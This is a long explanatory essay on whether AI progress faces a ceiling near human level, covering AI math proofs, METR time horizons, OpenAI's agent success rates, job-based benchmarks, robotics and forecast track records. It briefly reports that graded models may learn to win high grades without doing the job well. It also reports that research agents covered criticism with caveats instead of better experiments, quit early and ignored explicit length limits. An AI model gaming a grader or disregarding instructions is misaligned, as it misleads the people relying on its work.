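The ratings of chess and Go programs show no ceiling near the human level. In 1967 the chess program Mac Hack entered tournaments and played like a modest club player. Thirty years later, Deep Blue beat the world champion. Chess programs didn't slow down after reaching that level. Stockfish's rating is now about 760 points above the best human's, which is roughly the gap between the world champion and a strong club player. In Go, AlphaGo Zero ended about 1,300 points above the human record.

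The ceiling in a game is perfect play. A careful child can reach it in noughts and crosses, so no machine can do better, but people turned out to be far below it in chess and Go, even after centuries of serious study. They are probably no closer to it in work that is harder to practise, such as running a company. However, very little paid work is like chess or Go, where the rules are fixed, no information is hidden, and a program can play millions of games against itself.

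### Two results about prime numbers

Mathematical research is a better test, because it is a profession and its problems come without a list of legal moves. AI has taken part in solving hundreds of long-open problems since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function:

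ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, and the points where it equals zero determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis is that all the zeros in a certain strip lie on the line down its middle. If so, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula gives that count to within about 1.1 million.

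In August 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but in the attempt it raised the share of zeros proven to be on the line. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other copies of itself vet its approaches, while people did little more than tell it to "keep going". The resulting paper, which names Claude as its author, describes a slightly larger role for people, crediting Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians then examined the argument, and Claude worked with another employee on a version that a computer could check. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard saw no way to extend these approaches to a proof of the full hypothesis.

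The full proof came in November, from a different starting point and with much more human guidance. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an easier, related hypothesis. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. In a statement quoted in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), Alpöge describes choosing the setting and then watching Claude get far ahead of him. He is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. The first version ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Zvi Mowshowitz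 reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

Claude got a partial result when it was encouraged and a complete proof when an expert chose the approach. The expert may have been essential, but other things also changed between August and November. In October, an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, an important stepping stone. Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or how much computing he used, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed. The proof shows that a person with AI can go far beyond what people managed alone in 167 years, but it is weaker evidence that AI alone is better than the best mathematicians.

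In some other cases people did less. Anthropic says that Claude spent eleven days translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. However, Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this tested long, careful work more than discovery. In July, Alpöge announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who was unimpressed because checking a great many formulas is hard for people and easy for machines. His objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns infinitely many zeros and so couldn't have been proved by checking them one by one.

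### Human examples and checkable answers

Even by pure imitation, a language model can do better than the people whose writing it learns from. This weakens one argument for a ceiling, which is that models start by imitating human writing and so should end up about as good as the people who wrote it. Suppose three doctors each make the right diagnosis 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. A model that learns to give the majority's answer will be right 78% of the time. If the doctors all make the same mistake, though, the model will make it too.

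Reinforcement learning removes this limit because it rewards correct answers, whether or not a person would have given them. AlphaGo Zero trained without any human games. Claude could not have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had written one. Where this kind of training works well, starting from human examples evidently doesn't hold a model to the human level.

Reinforcement learning works badly where nobody can score the results quickly and reliably. Mathematics is about the easiest subject to score, so success there is weak evidence that the method will succeed elsewhere. Claude could work through 650 failed ideas because it could find out that they had failed. A head teacher who wants to improve how a school teaches reading can't try 650 methods, because each one takes a year or more to show results, and by then the pupils and staff have changed as well.

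Claude's Riemann proof passed every check, but when Alpöge asked for it in words, he got 250,000 pages that he called an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'". No program can reliably score whether an explanation is clear. This case is weak evidence, because a proof that long would be hard for anyone to explain. But Mowshowitz also found in late November that AI systems were still remarkably bad at writing. Both observations fit the weakness in judgment that METR found in its newest tests.

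AI progress could stall in work where results are slow and ambiguous, but this doesn't look like a ceiling. People learn judgment from such results, so a physical system can do it. Developers can also pay experts to grade a model's work, or train a second model to grade it, although the first model may then learn to get high grades without doing the job well. If none of these methods works, AI could go far beyond skilled people in mathematics but stay below them in teaching or management for many years, until someone finds a better training method.

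### Problems where intelligence brings little

Some problems can't be solved by intelligence alone. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and six years to test on patients. A machine that designed it instantly would shorten the project only from ten years to six. It could save more time by choosing better drugs, since about nine in ten of those that enter human trials fail. But if a drug's success depends on a fact about the human body that nobody knows, the machine can't deduce that fact, and someone has to run the trial.

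Chaos sets another kind of limit, because tiny errors in a chaotic system such as the weather grow until they make the forecast useless. If errors double every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once its initial error has grown 1,000-fold, the forecast lasts about 20 days. Measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately would add only about 20 more days.

Other problems need too much calculation. For some puzzles, the best known method is to try nearly every combination, and each extra item doubles the work, so a computer that is a million times faster can handle only 20 more items. One of the AI proofs of 2026, which Mowshowitz lists as Anthropic's proof that VP is not equal to VNP, establishes a limit of this sort. Roughly, it means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a quantity called the permanent of a square table of numbers grows faster than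 any fixed power of the table's size. The proof doesn't settle the better-known question of whether P equals NP, which covers many practical scheduling and routing puzzles.

Success in mathematics doesn't show that AI can overcome these limits. Mathematicians don't need data from patients or weather stations, because the statement of a problem contains everything relevant to it. Even an AI that could prove every open conjecture would still have to wait six years for a drug trial.

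But chaos, missing facts and hard calculations limit people too. Nobody can predict a fair coin, so people and machines are both right 50% of the time. A limit protects someone's pay only if it stops AI below the level that person reaches, and nothing about these limits does that. Suppose the best possible forecast of a shop's sales is right 70% of the time and a skilled analyst is right 65% of the time. AI can beat the analyst by at most five points, but the shop has a reason to switch once AI reaches 65% for less money. Most paid work isn't close to such limits anyway. Bookkeeping, contract drafting and software repair, for example, don't depend on predicting chaotic systems.

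These limits are a better argument against the idea that very capable AI would transform science within a few years. They may even help some workers. If experiments are the slow part of research and AI supplies far more ideas to test, the people who run experiments become more valuable, at least until robots can run them.

### Learning on the job

People get better at a job by doing it. A current AI model can read a company's documents and keep notes, but it doesn't learn from its work in the same lasting way. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that this kind of learning is the main thing current models lack.

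Patel describes a dinner with a biologist who had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model to solve it. Patel thinks the reply overlooks that people are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training programme for each small task they do. These tasks vary, since another laboratory prepares its slides differently and the next day's problem is something else.

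As support, Patel points out that AI companies pay for special training to teach their AI systems skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. This would be pointless if the systems were about to learn such things on the job. One reply is that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, but says that people underrate how much of most jobs depends on knowledge of a particular company.

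He also notes that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and in December 2025 he put AI companies' revenue about 10,000 times lower. That gap has narrowed quickly. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue alone had reached $30 billion, about a thousandth of knowledge workers' earnings if those total $30 trillion. This is fast growth for a product that can't learn on the job, but people still do nearly all of the work. Revenue is also a poor measure of ability, because it depends on prices and on how quickly firms adopt new tools.

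Some people expect AI systems that do research to discover how to make machines learn continuously. Patel finds it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. Claude also lacks that ability, but in 2026 it supplied crucial steps in a proof that people had failed to find for even longer. Researchers can also test new learning methods by experiment, and AI has been improving fastest on problems where solutions can be tested. AI may still fail to solve this one, and a solution might be expensive to run.

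Brains learn on the job, so there is no physical reason that no machine could. Patel himself expects significant progress on it by 2030, and AI that can do nearly all knowledge work within a decade or two. If his objection is correct, human-level AI will arrive years later than it otherwise would, and until then people will keep the work that depends most on local knowledge.

### S-shaped curves

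On most measures, AI progress shows no sign of levelling off. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because growth towards a ceiling looks exponential at first. An epidemic, for instance, keeps doubling while nearly everyone is still healthy, and slows only as it runs out of people to infect. The simplest curve of this shape is

ability = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t))

where *K* is the ceiling and *t* is the number of years since ability was 1. Suppose, as in the example at the start, that a machine's ability doubles every year at first and a skilled person's is 500:

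| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 55 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 156 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 288 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 364 |

In year 6 the three machines are within 15% of one another, and even in year 8 the gap between the columns would be hard to see in data as noisy as METR's. Only the ceiling of 400 protects the person. The ceiling of 1,000 delays the machine by about a year.

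Growth rates reveal a ceiling earlier than levels do. With a ceiling of 400, the machine improves by only 61% in the eighth year instead of doubling. Growth in METR's time horizons has instead sped up, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to three or four. This is evidence against AI already being past the middle of a single S-curve.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in February that AI was nearing a ceiling. They fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and found that its midpoint had passed in June 2025. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. The best models of June 2025 had time horizons below GPT-5's three hours, so the ceiling would be no more than about six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, also in February 2026. This estimate of the ceiling was too low partly because they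 fitted the curve to hours rather than to the logarithms of hours, so the few newest models largely determined its shape.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. The basic curve had its midpoint in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The model's predictions matched METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's November figure of 27 hours is evidence against this model, but it covers only a few months. Ge and colleagues presented both versions as plausible alternatives and accepted that the data could not rule out continued exponential growth.

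The two-curve model also explains how a trend can outlast the methods behind it. If each new method raises ability tenfold before it runs out, three in a row raise it a thousandfold, and ability keeps rising as long as the next method arrives in time. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* points out that airspeed records rose this way through several generations of engine. The records stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, when nobody was willing to pay for the next generation. So AI could keep improving even if reasoning models reached a limit, but that would depend on a breakthrough whose timing nobody can control.

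Past results can't show which of these will happen. Of the four curves in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the one with a ceiling almost never reaches a one-month horizon, while the straight line reaches one around September 2028.

Astral Codex Ten recommends that people who know nothing about what drives a trend use Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *a* / (*a* + *t*) of lasting at least *t* more. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, it has a 78% chance of lasting another two years and a 50% chance of lasting another seven. But if the relevant trend is the faster one that began with reasoning models in September 2024, its chance of lasting another two years is only about 53%. The rule doesn't specify which start date to use, and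 it leaves out what forecasters know about chips, power and methods.

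## Do test results carry over to paid work?

Nearly all the trends so far come from tests such as METR's, not from paid work. A model that completes a 27-hour programming task half the time may still be of little use to an employer whose programmers do quite different work. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI agents succeed at work given to them by the companies' own staff. The success rates are well below what test results would suggest, though at OpenAI they have risen quickly.

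### What tests leave out

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, lists five ways its tasks differ from real jobs. Witkin quotes the list at length in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task, which excludes most work that people have to judge for quality. The model never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to limit its use of anything scarce, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. The environment usually changes only when the model changes it.

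Suppose a manager asks a programmer to fix a shop's slow website. The programmer has to find out which pages matter, remember that a supplier's system depends on one of them, get a colleague to approve the change, and avoid breaking the payment page on a Saturday. A test would probably include only the task of speeding up the code, with the slow code already identified and a target speed given.

The tasks in a job also depend on one another. If each of ten steps goes right 90% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, the whole job goes right only 35% of the time.

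METR scored its longer tasks for "messiness", or how much they share the awkward features of real work. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. The result is too old to describe current models, but it shows that success depends on the kind of task as well as its length.

METR found the same problem outside its tests, in a controlled trial where software developers worked more slowly when they used AI. This happened even though many of their tasks would take a person about an hour, roughly the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Research update* (2025) suggested that automatic scoring partly explains the gap, because reinforcement learning may improve models most on the tasks that testers can most easily include.

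### OpenAI's records of its own work

The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks estimated to take four to eight hours.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two that the Russian technology site ixbt reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

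| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Programming ranks last, which is surprising because AI companies have trained their models most intensively for it. Broader categories show a similar pattern. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks between August and October, but only 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure. One plausible reason is that new code has to fit into a large system with many undocumented conventions, while someone watching a training run mostly needs to notice when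 a number looks wrong. The tasks may also differ in length, which would affect the comparison.

No person checked each result. OpenAI described its method in an earlier report, published in September with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent classified each piece of work as a success or failure and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain, which can affect the success rate considerably. If a fifth of all outcomes were uncertain and 46% of the rest were successes, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so the two reports' figures are not strictly comparable.

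OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Success rates would understate progress if researchers handed over harder work as agents improved, and overstate it if they learned to delegate only the jobs agents are good at.

A task can also count as a success even if a person helped. In the September data, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, so someone who delegates a task still has to check it.

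Researchers still find the agents useful. OpenAI reported in September that one team had stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with experiments after attendance fell. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. Taken literally, this means that six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without them, so agents make each person roughly 1.7 times as productive. That is a large gain, but far less than the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees reported. Answers to hypothetical questions aren't very reliable, and the respondents were judging their own company's product.

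### What the agents cost

The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 in September and a little over $600 in mid-August. The top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. The October median comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, more than almost any employer pays a programmer. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, because its prices include a margin.

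Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. If this figure and the $2,400 are for the same typical researcher, an agent costs about $53 an hour, close to the lowest rate METR pays its human testers. The comparison is rough because an agent may do far more or far less in an hour than a person.

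Whether an agent is worth its price depends on how often it succeeds. Suppose a task takes a person three hours at $100 an hour, and the person does it whenever the agent fails. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time saves an average of $138 in human labour. If checking its work takes half an hour, or $50, the employer gains as long as the agent costs less than $88. At March's success rate of 23%, the limit would have been only $19, so doubling the success rate more than quadrupled the most the employer could pay without losing money. This assumes that the checker catches every failure. Where an unnoticed mistake is expensive, as in payroll or medicine, the agent may not be worth using even if it is free.

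Premise 4, that human-level systems would be cheap and numerous, isn't yet true of the best agents when they are used heavily. The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly, but researchers have responded by running more agents on harder work.

### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that the best-known charts greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The figure is about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini Argon. Estimates based on benchmarks are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times higher.

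The 16-minute figure is reasonable. METR's S-shaped curve, fitted to OpenAI's two October success rates, also gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The nine-hour figure is less certain because it relies on the rule of thumb that links ECI scores to time horizons. METR's own chart had reached an 80% horizon of four hours by early 2026, which is 15 times the 16-minute figure. OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October, so a fair comparison would probably show a somewhat larger gap.

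Much of the gap may come from differences in whose time is counted. METR's human testers are new to the code and spend part of their time working out what the problem is. On a set of issues from METR's own software, the staff who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than these outsiders. If OpenAI's estimates describe people who already know the code, a task it lists as one hour might take METR's testers ten hours. That alone would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold.

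Naam's own adjustment goes in the same direction, raising OpenAI's figure to allow for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible as given and for faults in the tools the agents used. Such failures can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks fail whatever the agent does, it must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, that would cut the horizon from 70 minutes to about seven. Naam says uncertainty about this adjustment doesn't much change the overall conclusions.

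When adjusting the results, it is fair to leave out impossible tasks, since a person can't do them either. It is less fair to leave out tasks with ambiguous instructions, because employers pay partly for an employee's ability to ask what the boss meant, or to know already.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This matters more than the size of the gap, since a gap of constant size only delays the arrival of human-level AI. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates for March and October gives a rough check:

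| Success standard | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 hours | 12 hours | 3 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Each column is based on only two success rates, so the figures far from the two-to-eight-hour range are little more than guesses. Still, they suggest that Naam is right about the 80% standard and that the critics' case is much weaker at 50%, where agents have improved nearly as fast on real work as on METR's tests. They have become much better at long tasks but only slightly better at finishing short ones reliably.

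The 80% row also depends heavily on how many tasks were impossible. If 15% were impossible in each month, leaving them out raises October's 80% horizon to 34 minutes and cuts the doubling time from 19 months to about seven.

Witkin gives another reason to doubt METR's growth rate. Knowing a system well may speed people up more on long tasks than on short ones, so METR's human times may be most inflated for the longest tasks. In an extreme case, insiders would be five times faster on one-hour tasks and 18 times faster on 27-hour ones. The best models' time horizon would then have grown from 12 minutes to 90 minutes in the 20 months since March 2025. It would have doubled about every seven months instead of every four, which is still more than threefold growth a year.

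We can use these rates to estimate how long real work will lag behind test results. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. If OpenAI's horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will reach METR's current figure in about a year and a half. At 80% success, reaching nine hours would take about eight years on the unadjusted figures, but only two and a half if 15% of the tasks were impossible. The 50% delay matters most to employers who can easily check the work, and the 80% delay to those who can't.

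### Work that needs judgement

Hardly anyone disputes that AI is weaker on tasks where a program can't score the result. METR's November update included two such tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR also rated the newest models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both can be true, since a design may be good enough to pass and still not be worth using when METR has specialists who can do better. The press account is mostly about how well the models perform now, while Kinniment and colleagues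 also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. Two grades on a rough scale are weak evidence of how fast models are improving, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology in August, describes a more detailed test by Narayanan, Kapoor and their collaborators. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers on AI to write down the papers' main research questions, then gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars of credit and plenty of computing power to answer them. Since the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or looked them up.

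The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never really changed course afterwards. When their own AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of doing better experiments. They also stopped early, with more than half the budget unspent, and ignored explicit limits on paper length.

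Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have favoured their own approach to the question. Some of the failures look fairly easy to fix, because a program can check whether a paper is too long or a budget unspent, and developers can use those checks in training. Giving up a good idea too soon is harder to fix, because someone has to pursue the idea to learn that it was good, and that can take months.

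OpenAI's researchers likewise told the company that agents are worse than people at choosing which ideas to pursue and at judging the quality of code, data and writing. One of them had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

### Tests made from paid jobs

Research at an AI company is an unusual job, but GDPval, a test OpenAI released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, accountants and property managers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with an expert's, without knowing which was which. A model exactly as good as the experts would win or tie at least half of the comparisons.

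When the test launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If tests like this were a good guide to employment, AI could already have taken over a large part of office work.

The Remote Labor Index gave almost the opposite result. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published it in October 2025. It tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a person more than about 11 hours. Human graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

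AI nearly matched experts on GDPval but failed almost completely on the freelance projects in a test that appeared a month later. The two tests differ in both their tasks and their standards. GDPval supplies clear instructions and the necessary files, and its tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides. Many of the freelance projects require specialised software and several kinds of file that have to fit together, and an animation with a missing scene is useless to the client. A model can also win more than half of its comparisons on GDPval and still occasionally make a mistake bad enough to get a human employee fired.

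Both sets of scores come from models that are about a year old or more, and newer ones should do much better. The difference between the tests is more informative than either score. GDPval is closer to doing a single task in a well-organised office, while the Remote Labor Index is closer to hiring someone and letting them work unsupervised. The Remote Labor Index matters more for wages, because an employer who has to prepare every task and check every result still needs a person who understands the work.

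### Physical work

None of these tests involves moving physical objects. Robots have generally lagged behind office software, partly because they can't learn from the internet how hard to grip a wet towel. Folding laundry used to be a standard example of what robots couldn't do. In July 2026, *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) described robots that had folded nine types of garment with a 99.1% success rate. They completed 778 folds and failed about seven times.

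The robots' developers gave most of the credit to a stronger pretrained model. The model could learn a new behaviour from a single demonstration, and what it learned from a small amount of the developers' own data increasingly carried over to new places. If that holds for other physical tasks, robots could improve as language models did, without a separate engineering project for each job.

A 99.1% success rate is good enough for folding shirts, because someone can fold a shirt again, but it would be unacceptable for lifting patients out of bed. If a job took 50 actions, each with the same reliability, and the robot had no chance to recover from a mistake, it would succeed only 64% of the time. The developers say the remaining failures come largely from rare situations that appear only after a robot has worked in the real world for a while. A success rate also doesn't measure speed or price,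 and both would matter to a laundry. Companies can copy the software as cheaply as any other program, but they have to build, power and repair every robot that runs it.

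## How well have forecasts of AI progress held up?

Test scores and work records describe models that already exist, so predicting what AI will be able to do in 2028 requires extrapolating from them. People have been publishing dated forecasts of this kind for long enough that we can check how accurate they were. Forecasts of fast progress have been roughly right or somewhat too fast, and forecasts of slow adoption have held up well. Predictions that progress was about to stop have done badly.

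### Forecasts of fast progress

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. At the time, the best model had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and that the forecast was a few hours higher in case the trend had sped up.

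Seven weeks later, in March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours and had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours by December. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January forecast and far below the March one, so the revision looks less accurate than the original. The comparison is imperfect because METR had switched to a harder set of tasks, and the same models might have scored higher on the old ones. Still, Cotra had revised the forecast largely because of one model, whose horizon METR could estimate only very roughly.

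Cotra also made ten forecasts about particular feats, giving five about an 80% chance of happening in 2026 and five about 20%. If those odds were right, about five of the ten should come true by the end of the year. According to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI had clearly achieved two by mid-August. It had played Pokémon about as well as a ten-year-old and solved the hardest problem in the year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably achieved two more, in research mathematics and simple game design. No AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, but added that they were chosen partly for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

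The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and soon becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost everything. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its first year with events:

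| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Assistants that order food or add up a budget | Struggle to find users | Struggled to find users |

Across all the quantitative measures, progress ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the events that the scenario puts in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. That is a respectable result for a scenario that, by the time it came out, was faster than its writers' median forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

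Benchmark scores and data centre construction pulled the average up, but Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's boost to AI research, which drives the scenario's whole plot, was only 17% of what it predicted.

That measure then jumped. Using METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect that AI will be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

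These dates have shifted a lot. In January 2026, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu* relayed a report that many forecasters were moving their dates later because AI's performance was so uneven. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November, the group expected a harder milestone before mid-2028. Forecasts should change with new evidence, but when they change this much, the exact year deserves little trust. The November revision also relies heavily on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up. If AI's share was 44%, as in the alternative accounting that includes research compute, the boost would be about 1.4-fold rather than 1.7-fold.

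In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. In the Hinton Lectures, he said that estimates of a related risk, AI takeover, have no quantitative model or reference class behind them, so any figure is a subjective opinion.

If superintelligence has not arrived by November 2027, that would barely count against Christiano's forecast, because he thought that outcome twice as likely as not. A reader who started out trusting him equally with a sceptic who put the chance of superintelligence by then at 3% should still give his view about 41% of the weight. If superintelligence does arrive by then, his view should get about 92%.

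Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks, so Redwood's doubts look justified.

### Predictions of a wall

In March 2022, Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and the best time horizon has since gone from about 30 seconds to 27 hours. Marcus's narrower criticisms have held up better than the title. He argued that deep learning systems were unreliable and needed to be combined with older, rule-based software. They are still unreliable in ways that are hard to predict, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended on a rule-based program to check it.

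Pessimism returned in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI's flat pretraining loss suggests that this was largely true at OpenAI, but reasoning and reinforcement learning were making capabilities grow faster than before. Sutskever's remark was about only one method, so people who took it to mean that AI progress was ending were mistaken.

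Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve in February 2026 that implied a ceiling of about six hours, and a model passed that ceiling the same month. The forecasts that human text would run out can't be scored yet, because their date range runs to 2032.

Forecasts of slow change have done much better when they were about adoption. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had published dated predictions in January 2018 that driverless taxis would start in a few places, with many restrictions, and spread slowly. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and by mid-2025 it served five American urban areas.

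AI researchers made a less dramatic version of Musk's mistake. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers surveyed in the 2020s gave later dates for AI to perform 15 of the 18 tasks that researchers had judged in 2016. Their date for fully automating truck driving also moved later. In consumer software, web browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity that act on a user's behalf have struggled to catch on, according to the Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), and a trial of shopping through ChatGPT at Walmart disappointed.

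### Surveys, and what the wording does

Surveys don't rely on one confident person, but their answers depend heavily on the question. Except in the last row, the table gives the dates by which the typical answer reached a 50% chance. The first four rows include physical work.

| Who answered | What AI must be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
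| The same survey | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |
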